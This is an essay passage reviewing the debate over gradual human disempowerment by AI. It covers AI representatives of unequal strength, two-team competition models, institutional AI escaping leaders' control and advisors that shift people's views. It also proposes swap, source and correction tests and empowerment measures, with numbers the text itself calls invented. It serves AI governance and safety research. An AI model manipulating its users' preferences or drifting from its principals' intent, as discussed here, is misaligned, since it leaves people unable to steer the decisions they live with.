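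Greenblatt doesn't mind if AI makes nearly all the decisions, as long as people decide how to spend the proceeds. Those people would be in much the same position as Ingham's autocrat, who controls interest rates he never thinks about. But Greenblatt claims only that some humans would keep most of the power. He expects power could become much more concentrated, and he doesn't think the typical person should find his argument reassuring. If a resident had no savings or shares, her representative would have only her vote to use on her behalf.

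### Representatives of unequal strength

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that personal representatives would help, and he and his co-authors had recommended developing them. But states and corporations pursue goals too. If only individuals had AI representatives, it would be unclear why the organizations that build and pay for the most powerful AI had none. If everyone had them, the organizations would probably have stronger ones because they could afford more computation.

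Rich companies already have better lawyers than most people. Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap, because both sides now rely on human brains. A resident who sues the bus company faces the cleverest person the company can hire, and she might outwit him. She would have less chance if she had a cheap model and the company could run the best one available for as long as it wanted. Companies also lose information as it passes between employees, and AI could largely prevent this.

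The company's AI systems could work together more easily than the residents', even if they were no cleverer. Suppose the company's draft contract with the town contains a clause that would cost each of the 1,000 residents £20, and finding it takes £300 of computing. An AI that acts for only one resident won't spend £300 to save her £20, although the residents could split the cost and pay 30p each.

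Loyal representatives could probably solve this problem. Each could promise 30p if the others did the same, and AI systems could exchange 1,000 such promises very quickly. The problem would be harder if the clause hurt the estate at the edge of town but benefited the centre. One of Kulveit's co-authors says he is not certain that representatives would fail at such problems. He thinks it depends on whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a position they could not back down from. The weaker ones might refuse a complicated deal, fearing it would eventually leave them powerless.

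A council could avoid the need for promises by charging everyone 30p and hiring an auditor. Kulveit similarly thinks that whole societies need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens, and that personal AI can't replace it. This makes the proposal partly circular, because AI representatives were supposed to help people keep control of the state, but they may only work well if people already control it.

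Another critic in the online debate doubts that AI representatives would arrive in time. While AI is still imperfect, skilled users get more out of it, so a company's legal department would benefit more than a tired nurse. By the time AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, the company may have won most of what it wanted. People with no income would also need someone else to pay for their representatives. If the government paid, it could require the representatives to put the law ahead of the people they represent, and then change the law.

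### Two teams

A defender of the hypothesis uses a simple model to explain why self-interest might not be enough to keep people in control. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same, but also insist on staying in charge. The more powerful team then survives. He predicts that A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in power.

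Under this rule, even a small disadvantage eliminates a team. Suppose the teams start equal, and A grows by 10% a week but B grows by only 8%, because B's AI has to wait for people to approve its actions. After one week, B has 49.5% of the total and is eliminated.

Greenblatt asks why both teams can't survive. If both survive, B's share falls to 28% after one year and 5% after three. But B is about 55 times larger after the first year than when it started, and its people still control everything it owns.

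He also doubts that B would have to grow more slowly. A loyal AI could build and invest exactly as A's does, set aside a little to keep people safe, and let them decide later what to do with the rest. If staying in charge means only a four-week delay at the start, while B's people make sure their AI is loyal, then B falls behind once and keeps the same share from then on.

| Cost of keeping people in charge | B's share after one week | After one year | After three years |
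|---|---|---|---|
| B grows by 8% a week instead of 10% | 49.5% | 28% | 5% |
| B doesn't grow for four weeks, then grows by 10% a week | 48% | 41% | 41% |

The defender of the hypothesis expects the competitive disadvantage to continue, because people would have to check each new AI system and competitors who skipped the checks would pull ahead. A person with a loyal AI would still be tempted to take risks to keep up. Her AI might tell her that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being loyal, and she might accept. If she accepted seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was loyal would be below 50%.

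The two sides also disagree about how small a share people can live on. Greenblatt says that feeding everyone costs about 1% of the world's output today, and would cost a smaller fraction of a bigger economy. Another participant replied that people want to live as comfortably as they do now, which takes closer to all of today's output. An economy 55 times larger than today's could afford that too.

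Duvenaud expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. In his interview with Wiblin, he imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land. Others come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings they consider more deserving. The family's survival would then depend on whether others still respected its property.

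Greenblatt's objection works well against the claim that B must disappear, but under the control-based definition, survival isn't enough. With 5% of the total, the people in B can decide what to do with their own factories, but they can't stop A from polluting the air both teams breathe. Greenblatt accepts that such harm could in principle leave everyone with almost nothing, even if all AI were loyal, but he doesn't see a very plausible way for it to happen.

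### Would leaders ask, and could they act on the answer?

Greenblatt's case depends on powerful people asking their AI where things are heading and changing course if they don't like the answer. Kulveit doubts they are free to do so. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution more than she directs it, and gets status and money in return. So an AI that works for her institution might not be loyal to her.

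Kulveit develops this point in a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson. He argues that if a government's AI is loyal to the state in general, politicians will end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. Kulveit compares the politicians in the first case to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over what they collect or how the government spends it.

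Another commenter objected that British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. This is a good reply to the idea that rulers would lose power without noticing, but it is less reassuring about whether they could keep it, since both kings saw the threat and still lost.

Kulveit also asks what a helpful, law-abiding assistant could say to someone who wanted to avoid disempowerment. Suppose it concluded that the government needed massive reform, but the law barred it from advising anyone on how to destabilize the government, and overseers loyal to the government were watching. Kulveit jokes that the assistant would confirm there is a problem, apologize that it can't help, and offer mental health advice instead.

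In a democracy, the assistant could still explain how to campaign for reform. But this would be of little use if the officials who needed reforming could also decide which advice counted as destabilizing. Even with accurate information about what its user wants, the assistant could then be unable to help her get it.

Good advice also only helps people who are willing to take it. Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the debate, suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make unwise people wise. Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have advised against them. Byrnes sees no reason to think Chávez would have treated an AI's advice differently. A developer could instead build an AI that might make people wiser by giving more weight to their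 considered wishes than to their immediate ones. But Byrnes points out that this AI would be manipulating people by design, so they would not really be in control.

One reply is that people who ignore good advice lose only their own influence, while those who listen keep theirs. Byrnes answers that some problems can be solved only if almost everyone listens. If half of the relevant governments let their AI negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

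People might also listen carefully to a loyal AI and still ask it for the wrong things. Kulveit argues that purely economic solutions ignore where preferences come from. If AI produces most of the culture people consume, it will influence what they ask their representatives to do. Wealth may not protect them from this. He thinks anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence even Elon Musk, although the people behind them have almost no economic power.

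Davidson replies that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. He also expects people who consume harmful content to do visibly badly, leading others to copy those who are flourishing. Another commenter thinks AI could make engaging content so cheap that pro-human groups could compete even with only 1% of the funding. These are reasonable conjectures, but owning the AI systems wouldn't help much if the owners had to compete for attention, as the clickbait producers Duvenaud describes do.

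### Would a few people keep control?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need AI to be misaligned or end with power concentrated among a small number of humans. If AI did all the work, the income would go to whoever owned it, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them, since they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that total disempowerment with alignment solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

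This is a strong argument against the claim that all humans would lose power. But by the control-based definition, a society steered by a few dozen people has already failed most of its citizens. A loyal representative could tell the nurse exactly what those people were doing and still have nothing to bargain with.

Davidson's argument about income also assumes that ordinary people can own a share of the new wealth and keep it. A defender of the hypothesis pointed out in reply that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. He added that someone who loses her savings today can live on her wages. If nobody earns wages, she depends entirely on the state to protect her property or pay her a pension.

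Davidson also looked for the strongest argument against his own view. If customers prefer flattery, companies might stop selling truthful AI, and deceive themselves about this so thoroughly that even their leaders no longer had it. A minority who still had truthful AI could protect their wealth. But if people decided by majority vote how to use society's resources, the minority would always be outvoted.

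This shows a limit of strategy stealing that matters especially in a democracy. An investor can copy another investor's strategy with whatever money she has, but the 480 opponents of free buses can't copy what the 520 supporters do, because the supporters win by outnumbering them. Davidson found his opposing case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it's unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this truthfulness may well carry over to questions they can't check.

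Duvenaud thinks that even the people at the top could lose out. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections. They could see what was happening but mostly missed out on the new wealth. A loyal and capable AI might have told them to invest in factories, though, so the comparison isn't decisive against Greenblatt. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to collect a small share of the machine economy's income forever. He thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when alignment fails or AI takes over much faster.

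His argument about protest is a bigger problem for personal representatives. States can tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have to go to work. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, a state that allowed as much agitation as today would collapse, so states would restrict people's freedoms. AI that made protesters more effective would give states a stronger reason to do so. According to the published summary of the interview, governments are also unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organize effective protest.

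People could vote for a party that promised to keep humans in charge, and their AI representatives could advise them perfectly about which party to choose. But Duvenaud expects competitive pressure to leave any such party without effective ways to keep its promise.

### Would people fight back?

Both sides focus mostly on what people would do through markets, elections and negotiations. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out much of what people do when technology threatens them. People organize, strike, riot and form movements, and others organize against them. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that would slow it.

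His examples include the Luddites, textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for instance, may be better placed to cushion job losses because of its history of regulation and social security. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect AI development.

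This weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth and global and gives Greenblatt some support, since people may react long before they lose their power. But it doesn't show that they would win. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Strikes work because employers need workers, but under the hypothesis that would change. People who wanted to resist would therefore have a better chance early on, while the economy still depended on them.

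Loyal AI representatives could help people organize in time, but would also help their opponents. Jedlička imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. If everyone had a loyal AI, both sides could mobilize faster, and it isn't obvious which would benefit more.

### What evidence would help?

Much of this dispute concerns a future economy that nobody can observe yet, but researchers could study parts of it now.

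| Point of disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Does keeping people in charge cost something once or continually? | How fast similar companies grow with and without human approval, followed over several generations of AI |
| Do stronger representatives get better deals? | Bargaining experiments in which one side's AI has more computation |
| Does collective action get easier as everyone gets smarter? | The same shared-resource problems given to groups of increasingly capable AI representatives |
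| Would leaders act on unwelcome warnings? | What boards and ministers did after accurate advice that went against their short-term interests |
| Do institutional AI systems serve the people nominally in charge? | What the systems do when a leader's instructions conflict with the institution's interests |
| Does AI-made culture change what people want from their representatives? | Long-term comparisons of people who consume a lot of it with similar people who consume little |

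In the first comparison, the trend would matter more than the size of the gap. If companies that kept human approval grew more slowly at first but then matched their rivals, the evidence would favor Greenblatt's argument. If they fell further behind with each new generation of AI, the two-team model would look much more realistic.

Researchers have begun to study how AI agents bargain. In budget discussions simulated by Anthis and colleagues, agents based on some models had more influence than agents based on others. This supports Kulveit's worry, although every agent represented an individual rather than a company. Kulveit's group tried to study how AI systems of different strengths bargain, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

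Such experiments could also show whether extra computation keeps helping. If it made little difference beyond some affordable level, a government could guarantee every citizen a representative at that level, and the nurse's representative would negotiate about as well as the bus company's. If more computation kept helping, the company could always get a better deal by spending more.

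## How could one tell carried intent from replaced intent?

Both sides of the dispute over personal AI representatives mostly assumed that the representatives would be loyal, but in practice somebody would have to check. If the AI delegates of 1,000 residents vote 520 to 480 for free buses, the count does not show whether the result reflects what the residents wanted or a bias in the model behind the delegates.

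The closest thing to an existing standard is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the term to a 2013 report by the NGO Article 36 and say it still has no universally accepted definition.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to give the term a philosophical basis. They point out that a person can be present without being in control, like an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. They set two conditions to rule out such cases.

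The first condition is tracking. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either changed. A record of correct results is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A delegate could make the same kind of mistake if it voted for free buses because its principal is a nurse and most nurses want them. It would vote correctly for most nurses, but it would also vote for free buses on behalf of a nurse who didn't want them.

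The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and also understands that others may hold her responsible for it. The benefits official did not meet this condition because she had too little time for each file. Two people may also each meet half of the condition without anyone meeting all of it. For example, the company that built the transport officer's agent might know that it tends to overlook Sunday services but think the officer is responsible for orders. The officer might accept that responsibility but think the agent overlooks nothing.

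Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as they are human. A system can ignore the person operating it and still be under meaningful human control if it responds to its designers or to legislators. A system under such control can also serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war meets both conditions for meaningful human control. A company could also meet them if its engineers fully understand its delegates and the delegates vote as the company likes, even though the residents control nothing. Meaningful human control requires that some suitable person is responsible, while the control-based definition requires that the people who live with the decision can change it.

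Those people also disagree. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) applies tracking and tracing to software that helps people negotiate fairly. It lists three principles for sharing a benefit fairly: in proportion to what each person has put in, equally, or according to need. If the council can afford only some free travel, it could favour the residents who pay the most local tax, give everyone the same discount, or reserve free travel for the poor estate at the edge of town. An AI agent that followed any of these principles would track real human reasons. Jonker and colleagues want people and AI to reflect on such questions together, with people making the final decision. Two negotiators may manage that, but 1,000 residents cannot each have the final decision.

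Towns hold votes partly for this reason. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society sets, though possibly not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. Similarly, the transport officer's agent should follow what the town decided even if the officer disagrees, while the nurse's delegate should follow the nurse even if the rest of the town disagrees with her. Testing an intermediary therefore requires naming its principal first.

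### The swap test

Tracking depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else. For AI delegates, a tester can check this by changing what the principals want and running the delegates again. This would measure counterfactual responsiveness, which Ingham's autocrat gets from his banker. The following numbers are invented to show how the test would work.

The council runs the test on copies of 100 residents' delegates, so the test votes don't count. It reverses each resident's stated view on free buses and counts how many delegates change their vote to match. It then restores the original views, runs the delegates on a different AI model, and counts how many votes change.

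If 94 votes change when the residents' views change and 3 change when the model changes, the delegates seem to be carrying the residents' intent. If the counts are 55 and 30, much of the intent comes from the model.

The difference could change the outcome of a real vote. In a town of 1,000, the second result would mean that about 450 delegates each vote the same way whatever their principals say. In the worst case, all 450 would vote yes, and free buses would pass even if only one resident in ten wanted them, because the other 550 delegates would add 55 yes votes. Under the first result, only 60 votes would be fixed, so the proposal would still need about 47% support.

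The tester has to count only vote changes that move toward the principal's new view, because a delegate that always voted against its principal would also change its vote at every reversal. The tester should also run the same model twice with the same view, since language models don't always give the same answer. If 3 votes in 100 change between identical runs, then 3 changes in 100 after switching models is no evidence that the switch had an effect.

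Switching models is a weak test if both have the same leanings. The council could first give each model a delegate's task without any person's views to represent, then choose two models that vote differently. If two models favour public spending and a third opposes it, switching between the first two might change 3% of votes, while switching to the third might change 30%.

A delegate may also have a good reason not to change its vote. Suppose the tester edits the delegate's notes to reverse the nurse's view of free buses, but leaves in the fact that she can hardly afford her fares. The delegate might reasonably doubt that she opposes free buses. A fair test would change the rest of the notes to fit the new view. It should also include smaller changes, such as keeping the nurse's support for free buses but removing her condition about the late service. If a free-bus proposal cuts that service,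 her delegate should vote no with the condition and yes without it.

What to swap is also debatable, because people's statements may not be the best guide to what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that learned people's preferences from their choices with agents that learned them from written instructions. About three-quarters of participants conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. Those who let the agent with written instructions decide for them expected it to represent them better, but on average it did worse. A delegate could therefore respond perfectly to what the nurse writes and still vote differently from how she would. If there is a record of her own choices, the tester should swap that too and see whether the two tests agree.

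Fulay and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate AI representatives as delegates in Pitkin's sense, by comparing their choices with the preferences people express. A trustee that voted for the nurse's long-term interests against her stated view would fail the swap test, even if she had asked it to vote that way. For a trustee, the tester should swap the nurse's aims instead of her stated view, for example by making next month's budget matter more to her than the next ten years.

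### The source test

Suppose the nurse used to oppose free buses. For six months, her AI advisor mentions their benefits whenever she asks about her journey to work, and she comes to support them. Her delegate votes yes. When a tester reverses her view, the delegate votes no, and when he changes only the delegate's model, it still votes yes. The delegate passes the swap test because it carries her wish faithfully, but the wish came from the advisor.

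Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognize this kind of case in people. A brainwashed person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. Their tracing condition is supposed to exclude the equivalent in machines, but it concerns whether a person understands the system. The nurse may understand her delegate very well without knowing where her own opinion came from.

Researchers could test whether people's opinions come from their advisors by assigning advisors at random and seeing whether people's views move toward those of their advisor. If people choose their own advisors, those who pick one that favours public spending may have favoured it already.

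For example, 900 volunteers could join three groups of 300. One group gets an advisor that leans towards free buses by default, another gets an advisor that leans against them, and the third gets none. Suppose that after six months, support for free buses is 58% in the first group, 46% in the second and 52% in the third. With groups this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than eight points between two groups. The 12-point gap between the two advisor groups implies that at least 12 in every 100 people would hold a different view if they had used the other advisor.

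Free buses would win 580 to 420 if the whole town used the first advisor, and lose 460 to 540 if it used the second. Even if the delegates represented every resident accurately in both cases, the result would depend on which company supplied the advice.

A gap does not prove manipulation, since the first advisor might have persuaded people with accurate facts. The researchers could then give all three groups the same checked facts and the best arguments on each side. If the gap closes, the advisors probably differed mainly in what they told people. If it remains, the advisors may have changed what people care about, or people may not like to change their minds twice. The researchers should also measure again some months after people stop using the advisors, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effect of a single AI conversation had mostly faded by then.

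Comparing the two advisors can't reveal a leaning they share. If both favoured free buses, both groups would shift towards free buses, and only a comparison with the group without an advisor would reveal the shift. That group would have to stay free of the advisors' influence, which is difficult when its members talk to neighbours who use them. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning advisors to whole towns, but they would then need many towns.

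### The correction test

An intermediary that does well on both tests will still make mistakes. A third test is to tell people what an intermediary did in their name and see whether their objections change the result.

Suppose the council shows 200 residents the comments and votes it received from their delegates, and 30 say that something is wrong. In 27 cases, the delegate corrects its notes and sends a new comment or vote, but only 6 of these arrive before the council makes its decision. The company that runs the delegates could report that they accept 90% of corrections, even though only 20% of the objections led to a correction in time for this decision.

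Telling people directly also helps to explain their silence. For example, few *Habermolt* users revised an opinion that their agent had submitted. A researcher could show a random sample of users their agents' opinions. If equally few objected, most of the other users would probably be satisfied too. If 40% objected, many users had probably never looked. With the users' permission, the researcher could also insert a false opinion and see who notices, just as an office can plant errors to test its officials.

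One person's objection should change that person's own comment or vote. It should not overturn a vote of 1,000 people, but enough objections should change the decision. If the transport officer orders an end to the Sunday route, the test is whether he would reconsider if, say, 300 residents complained. Their complaints would come too late if the order took effect the night he signed it.

The correction test can't replace the source test. If the nurse's advisor has persuaded her to support free buses, she will find nothing wrong with her delegate's vote.

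### The tests in four roles

| Intermediary | Swap test | Source test | Correction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Change what the voter says matters to her and see whether the advice follows. Then keep her priorities and change the model. | Assign advisors at random and compare voters' own views months later. | Tell voters what the advice got wrong or left out, and see whether they can still change their vote. |
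| Delegate | Reverse the principal's view and count changed votes. Then keep the view and change the model. | Assign delegates at random and see whether principals' views move towards the model's default. | Show principals what the delegate sent, and count the objections that take effect before the decision. |
| Summarizer | Rewrite the forty comments about later buses to ask for something else, and see whether the page changes. Then keep the comments and change the model. | Give readers summaries from different models at random and compare what they want afterwards. | Show the page to the people who commented before the councillors read it, and see whether missing points return. |
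| Official's agent | Change the council's instructions and see whether the draft order follows. Then keep the instructions and change the model. | Assign agents to officials at random and compare which priorities the officials later describe as their own. | Publish the order before it takes effect and see whether objections lead the official to change it. |

The swap test is least informative for an advisor, because the voter can ignore the advice. An advisor could also pass the test by adapting to whatever the voter says while gradually changing what she says, so the source test matters more here.

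Changing one comment out of 300 would prove little about the summarizer, because a one-page summary can't reflect every comment. The tester has to change the comments of a group large enough to deserve a mention, and how large depends on what the council has promised. If it has promised a sentence to any 30 residents who share a concern, the tester can change 30 comments to raise the same concern and check whether the summary mentions it.

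The official's agent could be following the official rather than the council. To check, the tester should restore the council's original instructions after changing them, then change the official's own preferences. If the draft follows the official's preferences but not the council's instructions, the agent is under human control, but not the town's.

### Measuring influence in general

These tests produce figures for particular decisions. Some researchers have proposed measures of how much influence people have overall.

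Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They haven't calibrated the scale, so nobody could tell whether a town scores 0.4 or 0.6. The scale also doesn't show how influence is distributed. If 100 of a town's 1,000 residents had full influence and the rest had none, the average would be 0.1, the same as if every resident scored 0.1. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that several separate measures may be more informative than one score, since oversight and people's ability to contest decisions, for instance, can change in different directions. This is a good reason not to average the swap, source and correction tests, because a delegate's excellent score on the swap test would hide an advisor's bad score on the source test.

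Information theory provides a more exact measure called empowerment, which is how much information, in bits, a person's actions could pass on to the future state of the world. If nothing happens by chance, someone who can bring about eight distinguishable futures has 3 bits of empowerment, because 8 is 2³.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong, using an abstract example that can be adapted to buses. Suppose a resident cares only about bus fares, but the council fixes the fares and lets her repaint seven bus shelters, each of which is red or blue. In each of three rounds, she can repaint one shelter or leave them all alone. That gives her 8 options per round, 512 possible histories, and 9 bits of empowerment. Now suppose she can't repaint the shelters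 but can introduce one of four fare schemes, once, in any of the three rounds. There are only 13 possible histories, including the one where she does nothing, so her empowerment is about 3.7 bits, much less than when she controlled only the paint.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about what a person wanted from what happened. The bus shelters don't affect this measure, since what she does with them has nothing to do with her goals. But goal revelation can stay the same even when a person stops getting what she wants. Suppose she has one of two goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time. If someone rewires the system so that each goal produces the other's result, she never attains her goal, but an observer can still work it out just as often, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. The swap test would have the same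 flaw if it counted all changes in a delegate's vote rather than only those in the right direction.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people get the result they are pursuing with how often a result would match a goal by chance. This comparison exposes vague promises. A council's promise of "better access to public transport" might satisfy 90% of the requests it received. But if the promise would also satisfy 90% of the requests residents could have made, the high match rate is no evidence that the council paid attention to what they asked for.

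A third approach, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), measures a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, partly because empowerment is hard to compute. These include goals she doesn't currently have, so the measure comes close to Ingham's idea of control. The measure also accounts for what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do.

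But applying it to a vote is difficult. Suppose everyone knows that free buses will win by 520 to 480. Whatever any one resident does, her chance of getting free buses is 1 and her chance of keeping fares is 0. In the simplest version of the formula that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these chances. The sum is 1, so her power is zero. All 1,000 residents score zero, although together they decide the result. They would also score zero if a company decided it for them. A measure of steering would therefore have to apply to groups as well as individuals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which has an AI system try to increase a measure of human power, acknowledges that it did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power.

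*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures an AI advisor's influence as the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. This can be lower than the share that matches its advice, because her own choices sometimes match it too. Suppose the nurse would take the recommended bus 70% of the time without an advisor and takes it 80% of the time with one. In Oberman's model, the advisor's influence is one third. She follows its advice a third of the time and does what she would have done without it the rest of the time, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7, or 0.8.

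Oberman treats this share as something that can grow with use. For example, a driver starts by asking for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The model doesn't cover a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks her own way around it. It also leaves out changes in what people want, so it can't describe what happened to the nurse who came to support free buses. It would be more useful for measuring how much a town relies on AI to plan bus routes than how much AI has shaped its politics.

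### Is there an unaided will to compare with?

Oberman's measure requires knowing what a person would have done without advice. That baseline changes over time because, as Oberman acknowledges, unaided skill fades with disuse. After ten years with an advisor, the nurse might choose almost at random without it. A researcher who took the advisor away would then be measuring the nurse's lack of practice as well as the advisor's influence.

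A deeper objection is that nobody forms opinions unaided. The nurse's views on buses came from her parents, her colleagues and a newspaper. She may have had no view on closing the school until her delegate interviewed her. If she had no original intent, it is unclear what it would mean for AI to carry or replace it.

This is a good objection to any test that claims to uncover what people really want. But the swap test only compares two views the nurse could hold, wherever she got them, and the source test can compare one advisor with another. If residents' support for free buses differs by 12 points depending on their advisor, the companies' choices are influencing the vote, even if nobody can say which group's opinion is more authentic.

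The objection is harder to answer when all advisors push in the same direction. Researchers could then detect the effect only by comparing advised people with people who have no advisor, and eventually there might be hardly any of the latter. Researchers could record people's views and reasons now, while many still manage without AI advice. These records would become less useful with time, because people would have changed their minds about some things even without AI advice.

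Human intermediaries might also fail the tests. A councillor might still vote with her party if her voters' views were reversed. A rival who took her seat would cast many votes differently. She could easily do worse on the swap test than the delegates that scored 55% and 30%.

Some of this is how representation should work. People elect one councillor rather than another because they expect the two to vote differently. Similarly, the nurse might choose an AI model because she likes how it weighs long-term interests. A different model would then change her delegate's votes, but the difference would partly reflect her choice, unless the council's supplier had picked the model for her.

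The swap test also needs a human benchmark. Suppose two clerks summarizing the same 300 comments disagree about the residents' main concern a quarter of the time. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI summarizer because switching models changes the main concern it reports a fifth of the time.

Human and AI intermediaries with equal scores would still not be equally risky, because one AI model might advise most of the town. A source test that compared whole towns could detect this difference. Replacing a few of a town's human advisors would hardly affect its votes, but replacing its AI model might change many of them at once.
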